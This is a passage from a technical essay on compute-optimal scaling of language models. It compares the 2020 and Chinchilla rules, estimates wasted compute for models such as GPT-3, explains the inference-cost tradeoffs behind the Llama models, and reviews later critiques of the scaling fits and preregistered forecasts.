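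Some of Chinchilla's advantage came from other changes. Hoffmann and colleagues replaced Adam, the optimiser that adjusted Gopher's parameters to reduce its errors, with a variant called AdamW, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a test on a model with 680 million parameters, this newer set-up clearly beat Gopher's. They also changed the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. Although 94% of the tokens were the same, they thought the new tokeniser particularly helped with mathematics and chemistry. They did not retrain Gopher with these improvements, so it is not known exactly how much of the gap came from the allocation alone. The comparison at 10²¹ FLOP was better controlled and pointed in the same direction, but it covered a much smaller difference in size.

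Test leakage is another possible problem, because a model that trains on more than four times as much text is more likely to have seen passages from the tests, especially in benchmarks that measure loss on published books or articles. The group therefore put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and question answering, where they considered leakage less of a concern but did not claim to have ruled it out.

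The last weakness affects predictions for future budgets more than it affects Chinchilla itself. On log-log axes, the relation between compute and the best model size curved slightly. When the group fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of its budgets, the lines predicted different sizes for large models. The curve suggested that at high budgets the best models might be even smaller, and need even more text, than the straight-line projections implied. The group left this out of its main analysis. The corrected rule therefore had a milder version of the 2020 rule's problem, in which a line fitted to small runs overstated the best size of large ones.

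### From size to data

Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how much text models of various sizes would need if developers trained them optimally:

| Parameters | Largest training set for a model of about this size | Needed: training curves | Needed: fixed budgets | Needed: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 0.3 trillion tokens (GPT-3) | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12 trillion |
| 280 billion | 0.3 trillion (Gopher) | 5.9 trillion | 7.1 trillion | 20 trillion |
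| 520 billion | 0.27 trillion (Megatron-Turing) | 11 trillion | 13 trillion | 44 trillion |
| 1 trillion | | 21 trillion | 27 trillion | 94 trillion |
| 10 trillion | | 216 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

Even by the lowest of these estimates, a model the size of GPT-3 needed 12 times as much text as OpenAI had used, and one the size of Megatron-Turing needed about 40 times as much as that model had been trained on. DeepMind's collection held about 2.35 trillion tokens, so training any model in the table on enough text would have meant repeating some of it. Chinchilla was trained on the Wikipedia portion more than three times over, but on only about a fifth of the news articles.

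By the first method's estimates, a model with 280 billion parameters is the right choice only with 17 times Gopher's compute, and a trillion-parameter model only with about 220 times. In 2022, a laboratory planning a trillion-parameter model could get more from the same chips by building a smaller one and putting its effort into collecting text. The group recommended this shift, but added that larger datasets would probably help only if the text was of high quality.

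The supply of text looked like a possible limit for the first time. The case for investment had depended mainly on whether developers could afford enough chips, and now it also depended on whether they could find enough good text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) later estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. An optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need most of that stock according to the first two methods' estimates, and nearly five times that stock according to the third's.

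DeepMind's result was compatible with further gains from larger models. Within days, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 768 billion tokens. It used about five times Chinchilla's compute and beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks. In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) wrote that their formula predicted this, because enough compute can make up for a poor split between parameters and training tokens. For PaLM's compute, they recommended 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, which would have produced a better model that was also cheaper to run.

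Thinking changed quickly. The blogger nostalgebraist had doubted in 2021 that larger models would be much smarter, and wrote in a widely read post on the new results that "Data, not size, is the currently active constraint on language modeling performance". The post described recent landmark models as wastefully big. The study, by Hoffmann and colleagues, won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later in 2022.

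Developers took longer to change their training runs. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model released in July 2022, at about 2 tokens per parameter, and the Chinese model GLM-130B, released that August, at about 3. Both projects had probably settled their plans before DeepMind's paper appeared. The next year's models had higher ratios. Meta's largest LLaMA model, released in February 2023 with 65 billion parameters, was trained on about 22 tokens per parameter, nearly the same as Chinchilla, and Falcon-180B, released that September, on 19.

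By then, some developers were deliberately training well past the ratio to get small models that were cheap to run. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or 286 per parameter. By August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, developers were training models with downloadable weights on about 20 times as much text per parameter as the 2022 study had found optimal.

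## How much compute the earlier runs misallocated

The excess compute factor is the compute a run used divided by the compute a compute-optimal run would have needed to reach the same loss. A factor of 2 means that half the compute would have been enough. Calculating the factor for Gopher requires an estimate of how little compute DeepMind could have used to match Gopher's loss. Chinchilla doesn't provide that estimate directly, because it used nearly the same compute as Gopher and performed better.

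Calculating the factor requires a formula for the loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted DeepMind's formula to 240 points from one of its published charts, because the original fit was poor. Their version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Besiroglu and colleagues did not publish the factors below, which come from putting each model's size and token count into this formula. The calculation treats every model as if its developer had used DeepMind's text, tokeniser and training methods, so it isolates the effect of the allocation and does not predict the losses developers measured. For example, Smith and colleagues reported a final loss of 1.85 nats for Megatron-Turing on their own text, while the formula gives 1.99.

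### The calculation for GPT-3

GPT-3's 175 billion parameters give a size term of 482.01/(175 × 10⁹)^0.3478 = 0.05926, and its 300 billion training tokens give a data term of 2085.43/(300 × 10⁹)^0.3658 = 0.13209. The two terms add up to a reducible loss of 0.1913 nats, which brings the total loss to 2.009.

The next step is to find the best split of the same budget. GPT-3's compute was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, so N times D must equal 5.25 × 10²². The equations in section 5 give

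G = (0.3478 × 482.01 / (0.3658 × 2085.43))^(1/0.7136) = 0.1196

N = 0.1196 × (5.25 × 10²²)^0.5126 = 53 billion

D = 5.25 × 10²² / 53 billion = 990 billion

For that model the two terms are 0.08976 and 0.08534, so the reducible loss is 0.1751 nats and the total is 1.992.

The last step converts the difference in loss into compute. When every run has the best split, the reducible loss falls as C^−0.1783 (the exponent is αβ/(α+β)). The excess compute factor is therefore

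(0.1913 / 0.1751)^(1/0.1783) = 1.64

A model with 41 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens would have matched GPT-3's loss with 61% of its compute. That percentage does not depend on the loss floor of 1.8172, which is useful because estimates of the floor differ by more than the losses being compared do.

| Model | Predicted loss | Best loss for the same budget | Best split of the same budget | Excess compute factor |
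|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.009 | 1.992 | 53 billion parameters, 0.99 trillion tokens | 1.64 |
| Gopher | 2.000 | 1.978 | 67 billion, 1.25 trillion | 2.01 |
| Megatron-Turing | 1.995 | 1.964 | 89 billion, 1.61 trillion | 2.95 |
| Chinchilla | 1.974 | 1.974 | 73 billion, 1.34 trillion | 1.00 |

The losses in the second and third columns are close. GPT-3's loss was only 0.016 nats above the best possible for its compute, and Kaplan and colleagues thought two identical runs might differ by 0.02. But the reducible loss falls so slowly with compute that closing the 0.016-nat gap takes 64% more compute. Microsoft and Nvidia used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute on Megatron-Turing and, by this formula, lowered the loss by 0.014 nats. They would have lowered it by 0.045 nats with the best split of that compute between parameters and data.

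The proportion of extra compute a model needs depends only on how many times too large it is for its budget. A model twice the best size needs 19% more compute than one of the best size, a model four times the best size needs 94% more, and a model eight times the best size needs more than four times as much. GPT-3 was 3.3 times too large, Gopher 4.2 and Megatron-Turing 6. Kaplan and colleagues were wrong in 2020 about the best size, but their estimate of the extra compute required by a small error in size was about right. They estimated that a model 2.2 times the best size would need 20% more compute, and the refitted formula gives 25%.

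### How far to trust the factors

I would not put much weight on the second digit of any of these factors. The refit's standard errors are large. It puts the constant in the size term at 482 ± 125 and the constant in the data term at 2,085 ± 1,293, with an error of ± 0.02 on each exponent. DeepMind's original unrounded constants give factors of 2.4 for GPT-3, 3.1 for Gopher and 4.9 for Megatron-Turing. They fit the data worse, so the refit's lower factors are more likely to be right, but the gap gives an idea of the uncertainty. Both versions extrapolate from models with at most about 16 billion parameters.

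Two details suggest that the factor for Megatron-Turing is too low. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with unusually high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and Megatron-Turing had only 0.5. Its learning-rate schedule was also set for 340 billion tokens, but training stopped at 270 billion. This 26% overshoot is just past the point where Hoffmann and colleagues saw a clear drop in performance.

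The refitted formula predicts a loss for Chinchilla only 0.026 nats below Gopher's, less than half the gap that the published constants give. If the refit is right, Chinchilla's better split of compute between parameters and data explains less of its lead over Gopher, and the newer optimiser and other changes explain more.

### The cost in money

Smith and colleagues published enough timings to estimate the chip-hours needed to train Megatron-Turing. On 280 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, a training step on 3.9 million tokens took 60.1 seconds. At that rate, 270 billion tokens take about 48 days, or 2.6 million chip-hours. On 420 servers, the run would take 35 days but use 2.8 million chip-hours, because the chips work less efficiently in larger groups.

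At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run cost between $5.1 million and $5.7 million. With an excess factor of 2.95, about two thirds of that, or $3.4 million to $3.8 million, was unnecessary. The price is the weakest part of this estimate, since Nvidia ran the job on its own supercomputer and may have valued the time quite differently. At prices of $1 to $4, and across both sets of constants, the unnecessary spending ranges from about $2 million to $9 million. These figures exclude salaries, failed runs and preliminary tests.

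If GPT-3 cost $5 million to train, as Gwern estimated, and used 1.64 times the compute it needed, about $2 million of the spending was unnecessary. That is 0.2% of the sum Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI, so the mistake did little financial harm at the time, though it would have done far more at the larger budgets that followed.

### The penalty at larger budgets

The best model size grows roughly as the 0.51 power of compute, but under the 2020 rule it grows as the 0.73 power. With each tenfold increase in compute, the model size given by the rule therefore grows 1.65 times as much as the best size. The table shows GPT-3 scaled up in two ways. One uses the 2020 exponents, and the other keeps training at 300 billion tokens and uses all the added compute for a larger model.

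| Compute (FLOP) | Best size | Size under the 2020 exponents | Excess factor | Size at a fixed 300 billion tokens | Excess factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.15 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 53 billion | 175 billion | 1.6 | 175 billion | 1.6 |
| 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 410 billion | 2.1 | 560 billion | 2.9 |
| 10²⁵ | 310 billion | 2.2 trillion | 3.6 | 5.6 trillion | 13 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.0 trillion | 12 trillion | 6.9 | 56 trillion | 91 |

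At Megatron-Turing's speed and the assumed $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $630 million. If the 2020 exponents were used to allocate the compute, about $540 million of that would be unnecessary. Newer chips lower both figures but don't change the share that is unnecessary.

Developers have since reached budgets of this size. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 to train the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. If Meta had scaled up GPT-3 by the 2020 exponents instead, the model would have had 5.8 trillion parameters and an excess factor of about 5.

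The lower rows of the table are the least reliable, because they describe models with far fewer tokens per parameter than any run in the fit. They are also a little unfair, because the 2020 study warned that its equations would fail at around 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The rule and the copied token count

OpenAI did not follow its own rule for GPT-3. The rule gives 310 to 520 billion parameters depending on the batch size (section 4), and about 450 billion for the batches of 3.2 million tokens that GPT-3 used. The two larger models that followed GPT-3 were also smaller than the rule implied.

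| Model | Actual size | Size under the 2020 rule | Actual excess factor | Excess factor if the developer had followed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 310–520 billion | 1.6 | 2.9–5.5 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 440–730 billion | 2.0 | 3.3–6.3 |
| Megatron-Turing | 530 billion | 650–1,080 billion | 2.9 | 3.8–7.4 |

OpenAI departed from the rule and so avoided most of the waste that following it would have caused. The 2020 paper suggests possible reasons for this when it notes that hardware constraints lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than is efficient, and that smaller models are cheaper to use.

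The rule is still partly to blame because, although it did not produce the customary figure of 300 billion training tokens, it gave nobody a reason to question it. The rule recommended only 110 to 190 billion tokens for Gopher's compute budget and 130 to 220 billion for Megatron-Turing's. A developer who checked 300 billion against the best published analysis would have concluded that it was already more than enough.

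There is good evidence that Microsoft and Nvidia copied OpenAI. They chose their learning rate by plotting the rates OpenAI had used for the GPT-3 models against model size and extending the trend. They also set a token goal in advance. Smith and colleagues describe processing two snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to get about 150 billion tokens, which they added to existing collections. Their filter discarded around 80% of the text, and they stopped once they had slightly passed the goal. More snapshots were available, but they had no reason to think they needed them.

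Scaling up GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing's compute budget with the 2020 exponents would have given a 364-billion-parameter model with an excess factor of 2.0. So about half of Megatron-Turing's excess came from copying GPT-3's token count, and the other half was already present in GPT-3's proportions. The same calculation lowers Gopher's factor only from 2.0 to 1.8, so copying the token count did less harm in that case.

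By the refitted formula, 300 billion tokens is the right amount of training data for a model with about 15 billion parameters, so OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was close to ideal. Compute was misallocated when models twenty or thirty times larger were trained on the same amount.

The 2020 rule corrected the earlier habit of training small models for too long, but it overcorrected by a wide margin. RoBERTa-Large's compute implies thousands of training tokens per parameter, most of them repeats. For the same compute, the refitted formula gives an optimal model size of about 6 billion parameters instead of 355 million.

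Following a better rule would also have required more text than two of the three developers had. OpenAI's collection held about 500 billion tokens, half of what the best split of GPT-3's compute budget requires. Microsoft and Nvidia had 339 billion and needed 1.6 trillion. DeepMind had over two trillion and could have trained Gopher in the right proportions without collecting more text. The other developers would have had to spend some of what they saved on chips on gathering and cleaning text.

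### Paying again at every use

Generating or reading a token takes about 2N operations, so an oversized model costs more every time someone uses it. Comparing each model with the cheapest one that would have reached the same predicted loss gives the size of this second cost:

| Model | Parameters | Parameters of the cheapest equal | Compute per token, compared with the equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 41 billion | 4.3 times |
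| Gopher | 280 billion | 47 billion | 5.9 times |
| Megatron-Turing | 530 billion | 51 billion | 10 times |

For a popular model, the extra compute used to serve an oversized model soon exceeds the compute wasted in training it. GPT-3's training used about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP more than necessary, and each token it processes for a user takes about 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP more than the smaller model would need. The extra compute for serving users equals the excess from training after 460 billion tokens, or 15 months at a billion tokens a day. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* that demand for popular models can exceed billions of tokens a day.

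A larger model also needs more memory and more chips. During training, Megatron-Turing needed more than 10 terabytes of memory for its parameters and the numbers used to adjust them, and each copy of the model was spread over 280 chips. At the same 20 bytes per parameter, the equivalent 51-billion-parameter model would need about one terabyte. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that a smaller model also saves compute when a developer fine-tunes it, or trains it further for a particular job.

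### Why Meta trained small models for so long

Once use costs more than training, even the Chinchilla split is too large. Sardana and colleagues worked out by how much. Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the training budget and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total of

6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

A model with fewer parameters takes less compute per token in both training and use, but it needs more training tokens to reach the same loss. The more use a developer expects, the more it makes sense to train a smaller model on more tokens. When the model will process far fewer tokens in use than in training, the best model size and number of training tokens are almost the same as Chinchilla's.

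| Quality wanted | Expected use | Better choice | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| That of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model | 2 trillion tokens | 7 billion parameters, more text | 17% of total compute |
| That of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model | 10 trillion tokens | 13.6 billion parameters, 2.84 times the text | 28% of total compute |
| That of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model | 1.5 billion requests | 16 billion parameters, 3.35 trillion tokens | 17% of total cost in money |

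Misallocation can be much larger when measured in money than in operations, because a model generates its output one token at a time, which leaves chips mostly waiting for data. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text. Under those assumptions, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model that processes 2 trillion tokens in use needs only 1.3% more compute than the minimum, but it costs 36% more than the minimum cost.

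These savings assume that DeepMind's original constants are right, that the developer knows before training how much people will use the model, and that the formula still holds when a small model trains on a huge amount of text. An earlier analysis had suggested that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could not match the compute-optimal model's performance, however much text it trained on. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones were still improving at the highest ratios tested for them, up to 1,000. But the gains were smaller than a formula fitted at ordinary ratios would predict, so a developer who relies on such a formula will overestimate the benefit of very long training.

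Meta had already made the same choice with its Llama models, citing the lower cost of running small ones.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3, small (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Llama 3, largest (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

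Meta's account of its Llama 3 models shows that this was deliberate. An online tutorial, *Scaling laws*, quotes Meta's explanation that the largest model was roughly the compute-optimal size for its budget, while the smaller ones trained for "much longer than is compute-optimal". In Epoch AI's table of training runs, other developers also kept closer to the optimum with their largest models. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, from June 2024, was trained on 26 tokens per parameter, while the smaller Chinese model Qwen2-72B was trained on 96.

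The small Llama 3 looks worse than any model from 2020 to 2022 if judged by training compute alone. The calculation above for GPT-3 gives it an excess factor of 5.5, nearly twice Megatron-Turing's, and Sardana and colleagues' results suggest the true figure is higher. A model with 34 billion parameters and about 650 billion training tokens would have reached the same predicted loss with less than a fifth of the compute, but it would need more than four times as much compute to process each token once in use. Counting both training and use, Meta's model takes less compute once it has processed about 11 trillion tokens. It costs less money much sooner than that if generation uses chips as inefficiently as Sardana and colleagues assumed. Meta also lets anyone download the model, so other people pay much of the running cost, and many of them could not run a 34-billion-parameter model.

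By 2025, training above the Chinchilla ratio had become normal for models with downloadable weights. In August of that year, Epoch AI reported a 20-fold excess over that ratio, which comes to roughly 400 tokens per parameter. The ratio of training tokens to active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

Megatron-Turing and the small Llama 3 both departed a long way from the compute-optimal split between model size and training data. Microsoft and Nvidia made Megatron-Turing larger than the optimum, which raised the cost of both training and using it. Meta made its model smaller than the optimum and trained it on more data, accepting a higher training cost to lower the cost of use. The Chinchilla split minimises only the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. It suits a laboratory that wants the best possible model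 from a fixed number of chips and does not expect to run it much. A company with millions of users also has to account for the cost of running the model, so it has to forecast demand before it can choose a split.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. At companies like these, even a perfect split of the final run's compute between model size and training data would leave most development compute unaffected.

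## Why the first fit erred and how far extrapolations can be trusted

The 2020 study estimated that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute, while DeepMind's 2022 study put the exponent at about 0.50. Both groups saw clean straight lines on log-log axes, so neither could have found an error by looking at its own plots. In 2024, other researchers worked out where the higher figure came from, and DeepMind's explanation for it turned out to be mostly wrong.

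### Where the 0.73 came from

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's learning-rate schedule, which was too long for short training runs, had skewed the exponent. The mismatch could explain the exponent only if it raised the loss more for some model sizes than for others, because an equal increase would leave the best size for a given budget unchanged. Hoffmann and colleagues had not tested whether the effect varied with model size.

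In 2024, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested it in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by rebuilding the 2020 study and correcting one feature at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with models of 16 sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. Using OpenAI's set-up, they got an exponent of 0.835 on the larger collection and 0.864 on the other. Both are close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before adjusting for batch size, which lowered their figure to 0.73.

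The table gives the results for the larger collection. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row drops the learning-rate decay.

| Correction | Exponent for model size | Best size for Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
| None (OpenAI's set-up) | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 292 billion |
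| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tune the batch size and optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The last layer of a language model turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer's arithmetic out of their compute figures, which are therefore too low by roughly 10% for the largest models tested and roughly 90% for the smallest, where the last layer accounts for most of the arithmetic.

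OpenAI's warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model needs only 100 million tokens, so its training would end about 6% of the way through the warm-up. Small models therefore had to train far longer than they should have, just to reach a useful learning rate. For a billion-parameter model, the same warm-up is only 8% of a 20-billion-token run. Porian and colleagues made the warm-up proportional to model size.

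Batch size caused a similar problem. At OpenAI's fixed batch of 524,288 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this and corrected for it afterwards with a formula. Porian and colleagues instead searched for the best batch size and learning rate on small models and extended the trend to larger ones. Their search took about as much compute as the experiments for fitting a scaling law.

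Learning-rate decay, which DeepMind had blamed, had little effect on the exponent. At these budgets, the optimal run never used more than 10 billion tokens, and over that many tokens OpenAI's long schedule lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Matching the decay to the length of each run lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, and the exponent in the last row is 0.497 without any decay. Decay is still useful because it substantially lowers the loss at both small and large budgets.

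By contrast, shortening the warm-up and tuning the batch size lowered the loss a lot at small budgets and very little at large ones. The 2020 set-up had therefore raised the loss of small runs more than that of large ones, which tilted the fitted line. Statistical checks on the fit did not reveal this. The uncorrected power law had an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit, slightly higher than the corrected law's 0.997. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.82 to 0.85, but such an interval measures only how far the points scatter around the line, not errors that shift all the points systematically.

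The largest budget in these experiments was 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 23,000 times less than Chinchilla's. Yet the corrected line passes within 10% of the 70 billion parameters DeepMind chose.

### How uncounted parameters tilt the line

Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song reached a partly different conclusion in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They assumed that DeepMind's formula was correct and worked out what OpenAI would have measured if it had counted neither the parameters in the token tables nor their compute. For models shaped like DeepMind's, they found that

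total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the tables. The cube root appears because the tables grow in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows roughly as the cube of the width if depth increases in step.

For a model with N = 1 million, the embedding tables add 4.7 million parameters, or 82% of the total. With N = 100 million, they add 22 million, or 18%. So when N grows 100-fold, the total size grows only 21-fold. If training tokens grow in step with total size, as the 2022 rule recommends, compute grows about 450-fold, and model size grows as the square root of compute, an exponent of 0.50. If the tables are left out, the model appears to grow 100-fold on about 2,100 times the compute, which gives an exponent of 0.60.

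Leaving out the tables also distorts the search for the best size. Because the tables grow more slowly than N, a 1% increase in N raises the real size by only 0.45% when N is 1 million, compared with 0.88% when N is 100 million. Enlarging a small model therefore looks like a poor use of compute, and the search selects models that are too small at low budgets. Including this effect raises the exponent between the two sizes to about 0.81.

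The formula for the exponent at each size, with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, gives:

| Parameters, leaving out the tables | Apparent exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 0.52 |

The relation is a curve, so a straight line fitted to its lower part overshoots when extended. Pearce and Song simulated training runs across OpenAI's range of sizes and fitted such a line, getting an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's original ones.

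They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding tables. Switching from OpenAI's type of learning-rate schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, but according to DeepMind's explanation, it should have fallen.

Both studies therefore reject the schedule as the main cause, and both find that OpenAI's way of counting parameters distorted its small runs. They disagree about how much of the error this explains. In the experiments by Porian and colleagues, counting the last layer closes less than two fifths of the gap, while Pearce and Song can account for nearly all of it. Part of the reason is that Porian and colleagues set out to explain the unadjusted exponent of 0.88, and Pearce and Song the published 0.73. OpenAI's smallest models also had fewer than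 a thousand parameters outside the embedding tables, so counting probably mattered more in the original study than in a reproduction that started at 5 million. The experiments with larger models are better evidence about the mix of causes, although the share of the gap attributed to each correction depends on the order in which the researchers applied them.

### The 2022 fit under scrutiny

DeepMind's fit had mistakes too, though they mattered less. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the constants DeepMind published for its third method, the fitted formula, matched its own training runs poorly. Their refit was closer to the data for 90% of the points.

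Much of the error in the fit came from rounding the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted loss due to limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from how DeepMind set up the fitting software, which adjusts the constants step by step and stops when the improvement becomes too small. DeepMind had set it to minimise the average error over all the runs instead of the sum. This made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the software stopped too early. One of the study's lead authors confirmed the mistake.

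Stopping the fit early also explains why DeepMind reported so little uncertainty. Researchers commonly measure a fit's uncertainty by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data and seeing how much the constants vary. DeepMind's refits also stopped early, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values. The resulting interval for the model-size exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

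At Chinchilla's scale, the refit lowers the optimal ratio from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, which matches DeepMind's other two methods. Most of the disagreement among the three methods therefore came from the unfinished fit.

Besiroglu and colleagues had to read loss values from the colours in a chart, which limited their precision to about 0.01 nats. In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, Sun and Xiao (2026) instead used software that reads the exact coordinates stored in a chart's file, and recovered 115 of DeepMind's runs. A new fit gave an exponent of about 0.50 for model size, with an interval about 0.045 wide. This interval is more than forty times wider than the published one, but the fit still supported the central result.

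Even with the wider interval, a developer would waste little compute. From DeepMind's largest fixed-budget experiments to 10²⁶ FLOP, compute increases about 33,000-fold. Over that range, an interval 0.045 wide makes the highest estimate of the best model size about 1.6 times the lowest. A developer who chose the middle would be off by a factor of about 1.26 at worst and, by the refitted formula, would need only 2% more compute. The 2025 study *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* likewise found that the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters was fairly robust to known problems with the original analysis.

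DeepMind's second method has a different weakness. It fits a parabola to the curve of loss against model size at each fixed budget. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this gives a biased estimate of the best size even on synthetic data with no noise. A parabola is symmetrical, but the real curve is steeper on one side unless the exponents for model size and data are equal.

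The size of the bias depends on how much the exponents differ. With DeepMind's original values of 0.339 and 0.285, and tested models ranging evenly from a tenth of the best size to ten times the best size, the lowest point of the parabola would overestimate the best size by about 3%. With exponents of 0.5 and 0.2, it would overestimate it by about 17%. Neither error would waste much compute. But if the tested range drifts off-centre as budgets grow, the bias can change from one budget to the next and also distort the fitted exponent that relates the best size to compute.

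### Forecasts made in advance

A forecast published before a run is a stricter test than a good fit, because nobody can adjust the curve afterwards. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's loss before the run, but outsiders could not check the details. Marin, an open project at Open Athena, has since published its forecasts along with its models, code and training records.

Marin released its Delphi models in May 2026. The team fitted a scaling law to 81 runs at seven budgets from 3.3 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, then used it to forecast the loss of much larger runs. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, using about 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description published with one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss. At a loss of about 2 nats, an error of 0.2% is 0.004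 nats, close to the 0.003 nats by which DeepMind's repeated runs varied by chance.

The forecast run used nearly 300 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Together, the 81 small runs used about 8% of the forecast run's compute, if Marin spread them evenly over budgets that grew by a constant factor. That seems a reasonable amount to use for predicting the result, especially since the small runs also helped to choose the model's size.

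Marin next forecast the loss of a sparse mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them used for each token. Its training also took 10²³ FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast as 2.252, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the final loss was within 1% of it.

Marin began a still larger run in August 2026, training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them used for each token, on 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 25 times as much as either earlier run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well models predict text from many sources. A couple of weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was matching the team's predictions.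 Marin finished pretraining on 5 November.

Part of Marin's success probably comes from avoiding the mistakes of 2020. Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the warm-up takes 1% of the run, whatever its length. A formula sets the learning rate from the model's width, the number of training tokens and the batch size, so small and large runs both get suitable settings. During the 535-billion-parameter run, however, Marin changed the mix of training text and lengthened the passages the model processed. A forecast for such a run has to account for these changes as well as the increase in scale.

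### Equally good fits with different forecasts

In *Ambiguous Fits* (October 2026), Mlodozeniec and Frei gave a reason to be much more cautious. They took four published sets of training runs, including Delphi's 81 small runs and DeepMind's from 2022, and fitted the usual five-constant formula to each. They searched for other sets of constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended the most optimistic and most pessimistic of the resulting curves to 300 times the largest budget in the data.

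The curves gave very different estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss. The gap ranged from 14-fold to 146-fold across the four sets of runs. The true gaps may be wider, because the search could have missed more extreme curves.

Better fitting would remove some of this disagreement. The standard method begins with thousands of starting guesses, improves each one and keeps the best result, but it doesn't show whether a better fit exists. Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that its fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. For Meta's Llama 3 runs, a search from 32 guesses found a better fit than one from 3,125.

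But even a perfect search can leave the forecast uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed a synthetic example with ten runs to be ambiguous. Two curves had fitting errors within 0.12% of each other yet implied a 75-fold difference in compute. Because the example was designed this way, it doesn't show how often such ambiguity occurs in practice.

They propose reporting the full range of forecasts from all the nearly best fits. Their method divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates the lowest fitting error possible in each. It discards boxes where that error is too high compared with the best fit found so far, and splits the rest into smaller boxes. For a formula with three constants, finding each end of the range took under a minute. For the usual five, the method required too much computation at the precision they needed, so they used an ordinary search for the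 real data.

### Why small errors in loss are large errors in compute

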